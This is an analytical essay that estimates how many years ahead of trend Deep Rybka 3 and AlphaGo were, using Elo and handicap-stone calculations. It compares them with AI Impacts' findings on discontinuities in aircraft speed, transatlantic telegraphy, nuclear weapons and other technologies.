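previous rate = (2,935 − 1,631) ÷ 23 = 56.7 points a year

years early = (3,238 − 2,935) ÷ 56.7 − 1 = 4.3

This matches the four years in AI Impacts' chess study, but AI Impacts' analysis of the likelihood of sudden AI progress dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at "a bit over five years". Both figures fit the same gain of 303 points, which equals 5.3 years of progress, because the chess study subtracts the year that passed between the two records. The dates probably differ because the jump starts at the 2007 rating and ends at the 2008 one.

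SSDF has also adjusted its scale several times, which could hide a jump or create a false one. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it lowered the ratings by about 130 points in total in the 1980s, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with those of humans. The 2000 cut probably doesn't distort AI Impacts' series. SSDF's April 1995 list had a top rating of 2,439, while the series has 2,306 for the end of that year, so the older ratings in the series seem to include the cut. It is less clear whether they include the 1980s cuts. If they don't, the previous rate was about 62 points a year, and Deep Rybka 3 was just under four years early.

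Deep Rybka 3's record of 3,238 stood until 2013, when Komodo 5.1 reached 3,241. At the earlier rate of 56.7 points a year, the top rating would have passed 3,238 in the first half of 2013 and reached 3,275 by the end of the year. The jump was therefore a one-off, and progress over the following decade was slower than before, at about 26 points a year from 2008 to 2018.

### A better program or faster machines?

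SSDF replaced its test machines in the same year that Rybka 3 appeared. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) tried to separate the effect of the new hardware from that of the new program. The new machines had processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. The average program on the list gained 120 points when the machines changed.

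Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, did not change their hardware then, but their top ratings also jumped when Rybka 3 arrived. Grace found that the Swedish list's jump was larger than theirs by roughly the same 120 points, and concluded that the new program and the new machines had each produced a large jump. Subtracting the 120 points for the machines leaves about 183 of the 303 points for the program.

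The table shows how many years early Deep Rybka 3 was on several versions of the earlier trend, with and without the 120 points. The longest trend starts in 1957 with a program whose rating the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated at about 800 points. AI Impacts used this estimate in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) but could not find Moravec's source for it.

| Earlier trend | Previous rate (points a year) | Years early, full gain of 303 points | Years early, without 120 points for new machines |
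|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–2007 | 42.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| 1984–2007 | 56.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 1985–2007 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 2001–2007 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

All of these counts are below ten years. The full gain would equal ten years of progress only if the previous rate were 27.5 points a year, about half the actual rate since 1984.

The last row is the best comparison for the program alone. From 2001 to 2007, every year-end leader ran on the same kind of machine, a 1,200 MHz Athlon, so the rate of 37.7 points a year comes only from better programs. The longer trends include gains from faster hardware, so comparing them with a jump that excludes those gains understates how unusual the program was. At the fixed-hardware rate, Deep Rybka 3 was still almost four years early.

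There is some evidence that the program's share was smaller. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* lists the best CCRL rating each year for programs running on a single processor. Rybka 3 gained 87 points in 2008, about twice the previous year's gain of 43, so it was only about one year early. These figures cover only single-processor programs, while Grace followed the top of the list as it stood at the time, so the two need not agree. CEGT's figures are uncertain too. Its top programs all lost around 200 points at once in 2012, which Grace attributed to a change of method.

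### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

The Swedish SSDF list doesn't include the most famous chess computer, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Deep Blue ran on special hardware, while SSDF tests programs on ordinary computers.

Chess for All Ages' *Breaking the 3100 Barrier* (2020) describes a Chess.com video that gives Deep Blue a rating of 2,712 in 1997. With that rating, Deep Blue would have been 375 points ahead of the best program on the Swedish list at the end of 1996, which had 2,337. At the previous rate of 58.8 points a year, that lead equals 6.4 years of progress, and it came 5.4 years early. The list's top rating passed 2,712 in 2002, five years after the match.

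A generous reading of the match gives a higher figure. Deep Blue scored 58% against Kasparov, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points. If Kasparov was playing at 2,851, his highest rating ever, Deep Blue's rating was about 2,909, which came 8.7 years early. A ten-year jump would have required about 2,984. But the match had only six games. If Kasparov had drawn the last one instead of losing it, the match would have been tied and the estimate would be 58 points lower. AI Impacts also points out that the win doesn't show that Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov.

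These counts compare a specially built machine with programs for home computers, so they partly measure how much IBM spent on hardware. Comparing Deep Blue with the best earlier machines of any kind would be fairer. Grace collected estimates for such machines, including Deep Blue and its predecessor Deep Thought, and described progress from the 1960s until about 2008 as smooth from year to year.

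AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is also not on the Swedish list. AI Impacts put its rating at just below 3,500 in 2017, but read this off a small chart with unclear labels. The best rating on the Swedish list at the end of 2016 was 3,366. At the average rate since 1984, a rating of 3,500 in 2017 was only about 1.5 years early. But progress had slowed to 16 points a year after Deep Rybka 3, and at that rate AlphaZero was over seven years early. The comparison is also rough because DeepMind's ratings and the Swedish list's come from different sets of games.

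Some people think AlphaZero's real advance was that one system could learn several games, which a chess rating can't measure. AI Impacts had heard this called a discontinuity but had not investigated it. It thought that whether this was a discontinuity would depend partly on whether anyone had previously worked on playing many games with one system. A large jump in a metric that nobody was trying to improve would be less informative.

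### Chess programs after 2018

Our World in Data's series runs to 2023, and its values after 2019 come directly from SSDF. The top rating rose from 3,502 in 2018 to 3,586 in 2023, or about 17 points a year, so there was no new jump in this period.

This is a little surprising, because the best programs changed a lot in those years. Older programs judged positions with formulas that people had largely written by hand. Stockfish 12, the leader in 2020, used a small neural network instead. It was 44 points above the 2019 leader, less than an average year's progress. Lc0, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, led the list in 2022 and 2023 by only a few points. The single-processor CCRL ratings didn't jump either. They rose by 38 points in 2020 and 27 in 2021, according to rebel13.nl, compared with an average of 39 a year since 2006.

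The ratings may understate recent progress, though. Very strong programs tend to draw most of their slow games, and a program can't build a large rating lead without winning. A program that won 10% of its games against a rival and drew the rest would lead by only about 35 points. Newer versions don't always have higher ratings. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), Stockfish 15 has 3,574 points, 17 more than Stockfish 14 but the same as Stockfish 13.

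SSDF ended its list in December 2023, and we can't extend the series with ratings from other lists because each list sets its own level. For example, Stockfish 17.1 has 4,081 points in CCRL's (2025) list for chess with shuffled starting positions, while Stefan Pohl fixes it at 3,854 in his own list. Pohl thinks ratings have had no realistic human meaning since programs became superhuman. The CCRL list at least shows that no program was far ahead of its rivals in late 2025, since the top three were within 13 points of each other.

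### Are equal Elo gains equal amounts of progress?

AI Impacts' linear trend counts equal Elo gains as equal progress. In terms of results this is true by definition, because the expected score depends only on the lead of *d* points:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to score about 64%. An exponential trend would make little sense for these ratings because their zero point is arbitrary. Deep Rybka 3 would be 2.8 years early on an exponential trend through the actual ratings. If SSDF had added 1,000 points to every rating, the program would be 3.2 years early, although every game would have had the same result.

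Equal rating gains might not reflect equal improvements in the quality of moves. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo compare human players' ratings with how often they chose the move Stockfish ranked first. The relation was clearly not linear across all players at five Chess Olympiads, but it looked linear after the lecturer dropped players below 1,700 and an unusual point near 2,820. This supports treating equal gains as equal improvements for most of the list's history, but it is little evidence about the years since 2008, when the leading programs were better than any human.

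Some rating points may be harder to gain than others. Deep Rybka 3's 303 points equal 5.3 years of progress, and a ten-year discontinuity needed 11 years, so each of those points would have to count for about twice as much as the average earlier point. One way to check is to estimate how much extra computing speed a point takes. In the 1970s, the program Belle gained around 200 points for each extra move it looked ahead, while its rating was between 1,400 and 2,000. Grace cites an estimate that looking one move further ahead takes six times the speed, which would make each doubling of speed worth about 77 points.

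Doubling a program's speed added fewer points at higher ratings. A rule of thumb among chess programmers was 60 points per doubling, while Grace's breakdown of the 2008 hardware change gives only 0 to 30. Each point required about 1.3 times as many doublings as it had for Belle by the first estimate, and at least 2.6 times as many by the second. The jump could exceed ten years by the second estimate if all 303 points are counted. But 120 of them came from new machines, and without those, each remaining point would have to count for about 3.4 times as much as an earlier one for the jump to reach ten years.

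## Did AlphaGo jump ten years ahead?

AI Impacts' completed case studies don't include Go, and its wiki index doesn't list a trend study of Go either. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the main stages of computer Go but doesn't give an estimate of how many years early AlphaGo was.

A rough calculation with AI Impacts' formula suggests that AlphaGo was probably less than ten years early, though it doesn't rule out more. The version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 was about 3 to 8 years ahead of the long-run trend. If we use only the slower progress after 2011, it was 7 to 17 years ahead. Allowing for hardware brings all of these figures below ten. These are new estimates, not AI Impacts' own, and their inputs are uncertain.

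### How fast were Go programs improving?

Go players measure their strength in ranks. Beginners start at 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have their own dan ranks above that. One amateur rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player gets at the start of the game, so progress in ranks is nearly the same as progress in stones.

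Grace's 2013 study of algorithms found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Some of the evidence comes from the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000. Its winner played strong young humans, who gave the program a large handicap. The handicap programs needed to win fell by a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. It fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another time it didn't change for three years.

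Later figures come from KGS, an online server where programs play against people. The program Zen gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013. Neither the competition nor the server kept hardware fixed, so the trend of one stone a year includes gains from faster machines.

Progress then slowed, according to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay written just before AlphaGo's March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011, and an experimental version briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016. That is a gain of two ranks in four to five years, or about half a stone a year. Even this rate may be too high for the years before AlphaGo, because the January result came three months after the Fan Hui match, and Zen had reportedly gained from neural networks by then.

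Both rates are defensible, because one stone a year is based on thirty years of evidence and half a stone a year better describes the period just before AlphaGo.

### From stones to rating points

DeepMind rated its programs in Elo points, so we need to know how many points a stone is worth. We also need ratings for AlphaGo and for the programs it overtook.

Brundage describes DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware. The weakest version was rated around 2,200, only slightly higher than Zen and Crazy Stone, two of the strongest earlier programs. The strongest, a distributed version that ran on many machines at once, was rated well over 3,000. If we put the earlier programs at 2,000 and the distributed version at 3,150, the gap is 1,150 points. Either figure could be wrong by 100 points or more, but the value of a stone is much less certain.

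We can estimate the rating of the AlphaGo version that played Lee Sedol from Lee's own rating, which Brundage put at around 3,500. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and a score of 80% corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, so its rating was around 3,740. Five games are very few for such an estimate. If Lee had won one more, the same method would give about 3,570.

We can estimate the value of a stone by comparing AlphaGo with GnuGo, a much weaker program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives GnuGo a rank of 10 to 11 kyu on KGS and lists the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo, limited to one second a move, as 2,308 points stronger. If AlphaGo played at about 9 dan with so little time, the two programs were 18 or 19 ranks apart, and each rank was worth about 125 points on average.

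A stone seems to be worth more among strong players, perhaps because they make fewer mistakes and a small advantage decides more of their games. Grace notes that the top ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones. By a common rule of thumb, a professional rank is worth about a third of a stone, which would put the best professionals about three stones above 7 dan. The earlier programs were at about 5 or 6 dan and 2,000 points. That would put Lee four or five stones ahead of them, and he was 1,500 points ahead, so each stone would be worth 300 points or more. KGS ranks are slightly inflated compared with European ones, which could add another stone to the gap and lower the value to 250 or 300 points.

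### How many years early was each version?

If a stone is worth 200 points and programs gain one stone a year, the 1,150 points between the earlier programs and the October 2015 version equal 5.75 years of progress. If the earlier record was a year old, the new version came 4.75 years early.

The table repeats this calculation for three values of a stone and both rates. A player one stone stronger would win about 67% of even games if a stone is worth 125 points, 76% if it is worth 200 and 85% if it is worth 300. The counts are in whole years because the inputs don't justify more precision.

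| Version and what it is compared with | Previous rate (stones a year) | Years early, 125 points a stone | Years early, 200 points a stone | Years early, 300 points a stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015, compared with Zen and Crazy Stone | 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| October 2015, compared with Zen and Crazy Stone | ½ | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| March 2016, compared with the October version | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
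| March 2016, compared with the October version | ½ | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| March 2016, compared with Zen and Crazy Stone | 1 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| March 2016, compared with Zen and Crazy Stone | ½ | 26 | 16 | 10 |

If programs had been improving by one stone a year, the October version would be ten years early only if a stone were worth less than about 105 points. The average over the whole range from GnuGo to AlphaGo is higher than that, and a stone is probably worth more near the top of the range, where the jump took place. If programs had been improving by half a stone a year, the October version would be ten years early if a stone were worth less than about 210 points.

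AI Impacts' method compares each record with the one before it, so it would measure the March version's jump from the October version. No jump measured this way reaches ten years. The last two rows treat both versions as a single advance, which is also reasonable because they were stages of one project, only five months apart. Measured as a single advance, AlphaGo would pass ten years in most of the slow-rate cases, but at one stone a year it would do so only if a stone is worth less than about 150 points.

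The counts would be lower if the earlier record was more than a year old. Zen reached 5 dan by 2011, and a program that improved on that by one stone a year would have been at 9 or 10 dan by early 2016, close to Lee's level. Hiroshi Yamashita made a similar extrapolation in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. AlphaGo arrived about a year later than he predicted. Go programs had fallen behind their long-run trend, and part of AlphaGo's jump only brought them back to it.

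Popular accounts of AlphaGo often leave out these middle years. Some Go players point out that Zen was better than the vast majority of hobbyists by 2011, and they think that by 2014 it was a useful training partner even for people preparing to become professionals. A list of milestones makes the change look almost instant, because no program had beaten a professional in an even game before October 2015 and one beat Lee Sedol five months later.

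### Would AlphaGo have been early on ordinary hardware?

The distributed version of AlphaGo that Brundage describes used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. He found no other Go program that ran on more than about 36 CPUs. Facebook's darkfmcts3 was unusual in using GPUs, and it used up to 64. He thinks comparing the distributed AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes up the record for best play on modest hardware with the record for best play on massive hardware.

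Grace's 2013 study allows a rough correction for computing power. In experiments with several earlier Go programs, doubling the computing power added about 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. Going from 36 CPUs to AlphaGo's 1,920 is about a 53-fold increase, or 5.7 doublings, which would be worth around 570 points. That leaves about 580 of the 1,150 points for everything else. The October version would then be 1 to 4 years early at one stone a year, and 3 to 8 years early at half a stone a year.

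This correction ignores the GPUs, so it could be too small. It could also be too large, because Grace's figure for later doublings would be below 100 points and because programs spread over many machines gain less from extra hardware than programs on one fast machine.

AlphaGo's own test results suggest an even larger role for hardware. The weakest version ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and one GPU, close to what Crazy Stone used. Its lead of about 200 points puts it between zero and two years ahead of the trend. The other 950 points came from running AlphaGo on more hardware. DeepMind's main single-machine version, which had eight GPUs, scored between these extremes but was still well ahead of earlier programs.

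Hardware alone may not explain over 80% of the jump, however, because a program's ability to turn more hardware into better play depends partly on its algorithm. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a single GPU may have been too little for that design. Crazy Stone didn't use GPUs, so it couldn't have gained 950 points just by adding 280 of them. To separate the effects of hardware and algorithm, researchers would have to run the older programs on a cluster of similar power, as Brundage suggested, or compare AlphaGo with Facebook's darkfmcts3 on equal machines. But darkfmcts3 was offline by the time Brundage wrote.

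AlphaGo's hardware was also far ahead of its trend. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) estimates that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times the computing power of a system from twenty years earlier. Better chips account for a factor of 100 and more processors for a factor of 75. If chips had kept improving at the same pace, a team using the old number of processors would have had to wait about 19 more years for the same computing power. DeepMind did not have to wait because Google already had enough processors.

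### Team size and data

DeepMind also put many more people on the problem. Brundage estimates that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while one or two people at Facebook worked on darkfmcts3. Individuals or pairs had written Zen, Crazy Stone and several other leading programs, and university groups had written most of the rest. Game AI experts who met about a year before Brundage wrote his essay had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress.

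For this reason, Brundage doubted that AlphaGo had departed from the trend once we adjust for the resources behind it. He thought it was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule on reported performance alone, which fits the lower half of the estimates based on a rate of one stone a year. But his adjusted trend is hard to test, because nobody had measured how much a larger team speeds up Go programming. Some commenters add that such a gap in resources could arise because strong Go programs had little commercial value, so nobody had invested seriously in them before.

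Brundage also couldn't tell how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on the large collection of human games on KGS that it had learned from. In October 2017, DeepMind presented a version that had learned only by playing against itself. Grace reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May. Human games were therefore not necessary for superhuman play, although they may have helped DeepMind get there sooner.

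### Did a few new ideas break the trend?

In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argues that small technical steps can lead to large jumps in performance. He says that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance". In his view, an earlier AI system might contain 19 of the 20 crucial insights behind a later one and still have much less than 95% of its ability. AlphaGo's technical precursors arrived gradually, he argues, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength.

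Yudkowsky doesn't say how many years early AlphaGo was, and his claim doesn't require ten. A gap of 1,150 points is large on any of the scales above, and it means AlphaGo would be expected to score more than 99% against the earlier programs. Brundage would agree that AlphaGo was much stronger, since he mainly disputes how much of the gap came from its algorithm.

Other programs of the time support Yudkowsky's point about small technical changes. Neural networks helped Darkfmcts3 rise two or three dan in a few months, to a solid 5 dan. At the usual rate, this gain would have taken two or three years. Zen's brief rise to the 7-dan range was reportedly also due to neural networks.

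However, these gains also suggest that other programs besides AlphaGo were about to rise above the old trend. By January 2016, Zen may have been only three or four stones below the best professionals, and the Facebook researchers wrote that there were several readily available ways to strengthen their rival program. If such gains had continued, another team might have reached Lee's level within a few years. We can't know, because AlphaGo changed what everyone else was trying to do.

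Issawiki asks whether there was also a jump inside DeepMind. If the company had tried many designs and the second-best was nearly as strong, the public record would look more abrupt than the research behind it. If one design suddenly worked far better than the rest, the evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be stronger. The hardware tests don't settle this, because they compare versions of the finished design rather than earlier attempts.

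Experts' surprise is weaker evidence than the ratings. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected such a win to take about another decade. But Brundage knew of no careful survey of expert opinion, and other forecasts were shorter. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, who had helped to essentially solve a form of poker, predicted that superhuman Go would take at most five years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about a year later.

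### ARK Invest's estimate of ten years

*Three Takeaways from AlphaGo Beating Lee Sedol* (2016), by the investment firm ARK Invest, claims that AlphaGo brought progress in Go forward by more than ten years, a higher figure than Brundage's. The firm measured programs by how often they lost to professional players. It put the loss rate of chess programs at 0.04% in 1997 and 0.0004% in 2006, and thought that Go programs were about twenty years behind. It estimated that AlphaGo improved on earlier Go programs by more than a factor of 100 in one year, which it equated with ten years of progress by older methods.

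AI Impacts would subtract the year that passed, so ten years of progress in one year would be a jump of nine years. ARK Invest presumably estimated its loss rates from how programs would do against a typical professional, since they can't be simple counts of games. AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee, or 20%, and no earlier program could have had a loss rate a hundred times higher.

We can convert the firm's claim to Elo points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so cutting an already small loss rate by a factor of 100 takes about 800 points. At one stone a year, that is only 3 to 6 years of progress. ARK's figure is higher mainly because ARK assumes slower earlier progress, about 80 points a year.

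### Go programs after 2016

Fast progress continued after AlphaGo, at least within DeepMind. The self-play version won 89 of 100 games against the May 2017 version, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 points. DeepMind presented the two versions five months apart, and at one stone a year that gain would have taken between one and three years. AlphaZero then won 60 of 100 games against a self-play AlphaGo that had trained for three days, which *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* converts to a lead of about 70 points.

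On this evidence, AlphaGo looks more like the start of a faster trend than Deep Rybka 3 did, after which the chess rating record stood for five years. But the results come from matches between closely related programs, and a lead over a similar program may not carry over to other opponents. They also come from a single company with unusual resources, so they don't show whether progress sped up for Go programs in general.

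## How do AI records compare with flight, nuclear weapons and other technologies?

AI Impacts found far larger jumps in some other technologies than in AI. Nuclear weapons were about 6,800 years ahead of their trend and the first transatlantic telegraph more than 2,000, while AlexNet and the best chess program were each only a few years ahead. But smooth progress was also common outside AI. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had a substantial discontinuity, and the two AI trends are among the 18 that did not.

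Fifteen trends had a large discontinuity, and 12 of those had at least one that was robust. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events. About 60 of the 88 belong to three groups of closely related trends: structure heights, ship sizes and speeds across the Atlantic.

Grace lists only ten events that produced a large robust discontinuity: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7. Five others, including the Fairey Delta 2 and the Eiffel Tower, produced moderate robust discontinuities.

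The table compares some of these events with the AI records and with three trends that had no ten-year jump. For the jumps outside AI, AI Impacts used a linear trend, except for nuclear weapons, where it used an exponential one. The fourth column recalculates each count from the same records using the other type of trend, which is linear for nuclear weapons and exponential for everything else.

| Metric | Event | Years early | Years early, other trend shape | Robust discontinuity? |
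|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet error rate | AlexNet, 2012 | 3 (6 by its reciprocal) | 4 | No, under ten years |
| Chess rating | Deep Rybka 3, 2008 | 4 | 3 | No, under ten years |
| Airspeed | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 19 | 3 | Yes |
| Highest superconducting temperature | YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 140 | 33 | Yes |
| Passenger speed across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 | about 100 | Yes |
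| Weapon speed across the Atlantic | R-7 missile, 1957 | about 500 | 28 | Yes |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 | about 200 | Yes |
| Explosive power per unit of weight | "Fat Man" bomb, 1945 | 6,802 | 3.8 million | Yes |
| Particle accelerator energy | None | under 10 | – | No |
| Telecommunications capacity | None | under 10 | – | No |
| US deaths from syphilis | Penicillin, 1940s | under 10 | – | No |

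Several of the famous jumps are much smaller when measured against an exponential trend. The superconductor and the missile would be moderate discontinuities rather than large ones, and the Fairey Delta 2 would be no further ahead of its trend than AlexNet was. The 1919 flight, the telegraph and nuclear weapons were each about 100 years or more ahead of trend, whether the trend is linear or exponential, and no AI record that AI Impacts measured comes close to that.

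Grace found that penicillin was probably not much more effective against syphilis than the drug before it, though it was far less unpleasant to take. That earlier drug was itself a great improvement, since not long before it doctors still relied on mercury, and some deliberately infected patients with malaria. US syphilis deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used.

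### Airspeed and Atlantic crossings

The only ten-year jump in airspeed came from the Fairey Delta 2. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, Britain was far behind in supersonic design in the late 1940s, and the Ministry of Supply wanted an aircraft to study flight near and above the speed of sound. The test pilot, Peter Twiss, suggested trying for the speed record. *The Engineer* reports that neither the ministry nor the engine maker, Rolls-Royce, supported the attempt, but Fairey went ahead. In March 1956 the aircraft became the first to exceed 1,000 miles per hour in level flight.

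The jump in Atlantic crossing speed was much larger. Passenger ships held that record until 1919. In the data AI Impacts collected, their best average speed rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, a gain of less than a quarter of a knot a year. Ten years later, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots. At the ships' rate of progress, that gain of 80 knots would have taken about 360 years.

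By 1919 aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but this had not affected the Atlantic record because none could cross the roughly 1,600 miles of ocean without stopping. Grace compares the ships with the Wright brothers' first aircraft, which had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, close to the liners' record of 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft improved faster than ships, so by the time they could make the crossing, they were four times as fast. With enough range from the start, they would have changed the rate of progress in the Atlantic record instead of causing one large jump.

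AI Impacts counts seven discontinuities in passenger speed across the Atlantic. Four came after 1919, each equal to between 19 and 25 years of progress at the previous rate. Only one, of ten years, came between 1841 and 1909, when steamship lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular service. Airlines seem to have cared less about the record. In 1979 an airliner of a 1965 design made the fastest subsonic crossing, which someone could probably have done years earlier.

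AI Impacts takes this as weak evidence that jumps are more likely in metrics that people pay less attention to, partly because the records for ships are more complete. AI Impacts found no records for the 15 years before Concorde's crossing in 1973. But missing data can't easily explain that jump, because Concorde would still have been around 20 years early even if an aircraft had matched the 1979 time in 1965.

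### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in power per unit of weight, but early ones seem to have cost at least as much as conventional explosives of the same power. AI Impacts put the price of TNT in 1920 at about $10,400 a ton, in 2014 dollars. Building another "Fat Man" bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 if the whole cost of the wartime programme is divided among the nine bombs the United States had built by 1946. Conventional bombs also contained ammonium nitrate, which cost only about $5,600 for the same explosive power as a ton of TNT. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) gives closer figures, about $25 million for an early bomb and $21 million for equivalent TNT.

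These estimates are rough. The $25 million comes from a story in which an admiral asked the pilot of the aircraft carrying "Fat Man" what the bomb cost, and the pilot guessed just before take-off. The prices for conventional explosives cover only the material, so complete conventional bombs would have cost more. AI Impacts also had no long series of explosive prices, so it couldn't convert the change into years of progress at the previous rate. It concluded only that a big jump in cost-effectiveness was unlikely.

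Nuclear explosions later became much cheaper. A US plan from 2013 implied a cost of about $400 per ton of TNT, although AI Impacts warns that some of the planned weapons may have been refurbished rather than new.

Grace guesses that progress is smoother in the metrics people care about most, because people look hard for improvements in them and there are usually many small ones to find. She notes that the total cost of delivering an explosion may be an exception because it may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. One aircraft could deliver a nuclear weapon, while an equivalent conventional attack needed many aircraft and crews, which cost far more than their bombs.

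### Telegraph messages and telecommunications

The choice of metric mattered just as much for the telegraph. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by ship, which took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the average speed of a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length. By this metric, a message travelled at 455 knots over the first cable, compared with 14 knots on the fastest ship.

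The cable was slow for longer messages. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria took 16 hours to send, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten hours. The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer then tried a higher voltage, which ruined the cable's insulation after about 400 messages. The cable had lasted around six weeks. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable didn't set a record for long letters.

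A second cable made a lasting connection in 1866 and could deliver the short message 78 times as fast as the first. This jump equals 1,335 years of progress at the previous rate, but that figure depends heavily on the shape we assume for the trend, because the earlier records already include the first cable. If we treat the trend as exponential, the first cable's huge improvement makes the expected growth so fast that the second cable was only about 12 years early.

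Restricting the metric to the Atlantic also made a jump more likely. It leaves out inventions that could carry messages quickly over land but not across an ocean, such as chains of signalling towers, and the electric telegraphs already in use on land before 1858. A forecaster who looked only at Atlantic messages would have missed this progress.

Progress in communication looks much smoother in broader metrics. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no ten-year jump from 1840 to 2015 in the bandwidth-distance product, which is the data a system can carry per second multiplied by the distance it can carry it. This held even when optical fibre replaced copper cables. Fibre would have been a 27-year jump against an exponential trend, but the growth rate had already been rising, and the jump disappears against a curve that allows for this.

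The data also leave out small improvements within each technology. AI Impacts thinks the gap between the best copper cables and the first optical fibres was probably at most a factor of two, or about six years of progress. In 2023 it warned that this case study contains uncorrected errors but expected the conclusion to hold.

### Why did these records jump?

Nuclear weapons drew on a new source of energy, whereas earlier explosives released chemical energy. Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, estimates that nuclear sources typically hold about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. No sources lie in between, and the weakest nuclear source in her table holds over a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the strongest chemical one.

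According to figures Grace quotes, a kilogram of uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, so even a very inefficient nuclear weapon could far outdo any chemical explosive. "Fat Man" was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for its weight, which is only about 1/4,000 of that 17 million.

A better source of power doesn't always cause a jump, though. Grace points out that the first jet cars to beat ordinary cars were only slightly faster, and the record then climbed steeply as jet cars improved. She thinks nuclear weapons couldn't have started with such a small improvement, because a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction.

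A commenter on her essay disagreed, since weak nuclear weapons exist, such as the Davy Crockett, a small American weapon with the power of about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett was still powerful for its weight, which is what the metric measures, and asked whether a weak weapon would have been much easier to build first. AI Impacts' case study also emphasizes the chain reaction less than the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

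Thresholds offer a clearer explanation of the Atlantic records. An aircraft could break the speed record only once it had enough range to cross. A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, so it has to be going very fast to get far. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots in 1957, though this figure is uncertain. To be less than 100 years ahead of AI Impacts' linear trend, it would have needed a horizontal speed under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres. Any missile that crossed the ocean in 1957 would therefore have been a large discontinuity on that trend.

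Grace notes that a forecaster could have predicted this jump. Rockets were gaining speed more quickly than aircraft, and basic physics gives the speed a missile needs to cross an ocean. The large number of years comes from extrapolating aircraft speeds, which was a poor way to predict rocket speeds.

A surge of investment is another possible cause, but its role in the nuclear case is less obvious. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb, cost about $26 billion in 2014 dollars, about 90% of which went on factories and nuclear material. Grace suspects the money mainly made the bomb arrive sooner. That would barely affect the bomb's count of years, since the same bomb 20 years later would still have been almost 6,800 years early.

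However, the spending and the jump may have a common cause. If a weak bomb wasn't an option, the United States had to spend a lot to get anything useful. It also paid for speed, for example by developing several methods of enriching uranium at the same time. The war made such costs easier to justify.

A larger budget can contribute more directly by buying a larger or stronger version of something that already exists. AlphaGo may be an example, since much of its lead probably came from Google's hardware and the size of its team. Grace could find little reason for the size of the ship Great Eastern except that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. The ship apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

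The German gun on Grace's list, the Paris Gun of 1918, fired shells about 42 kilometres into the air, which put it 227 years ahead of the altitude trend. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Its purpose was to frighten the people of Paris. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. A jump in one quality can therefore happen because a builder was willing to sacrifice others.

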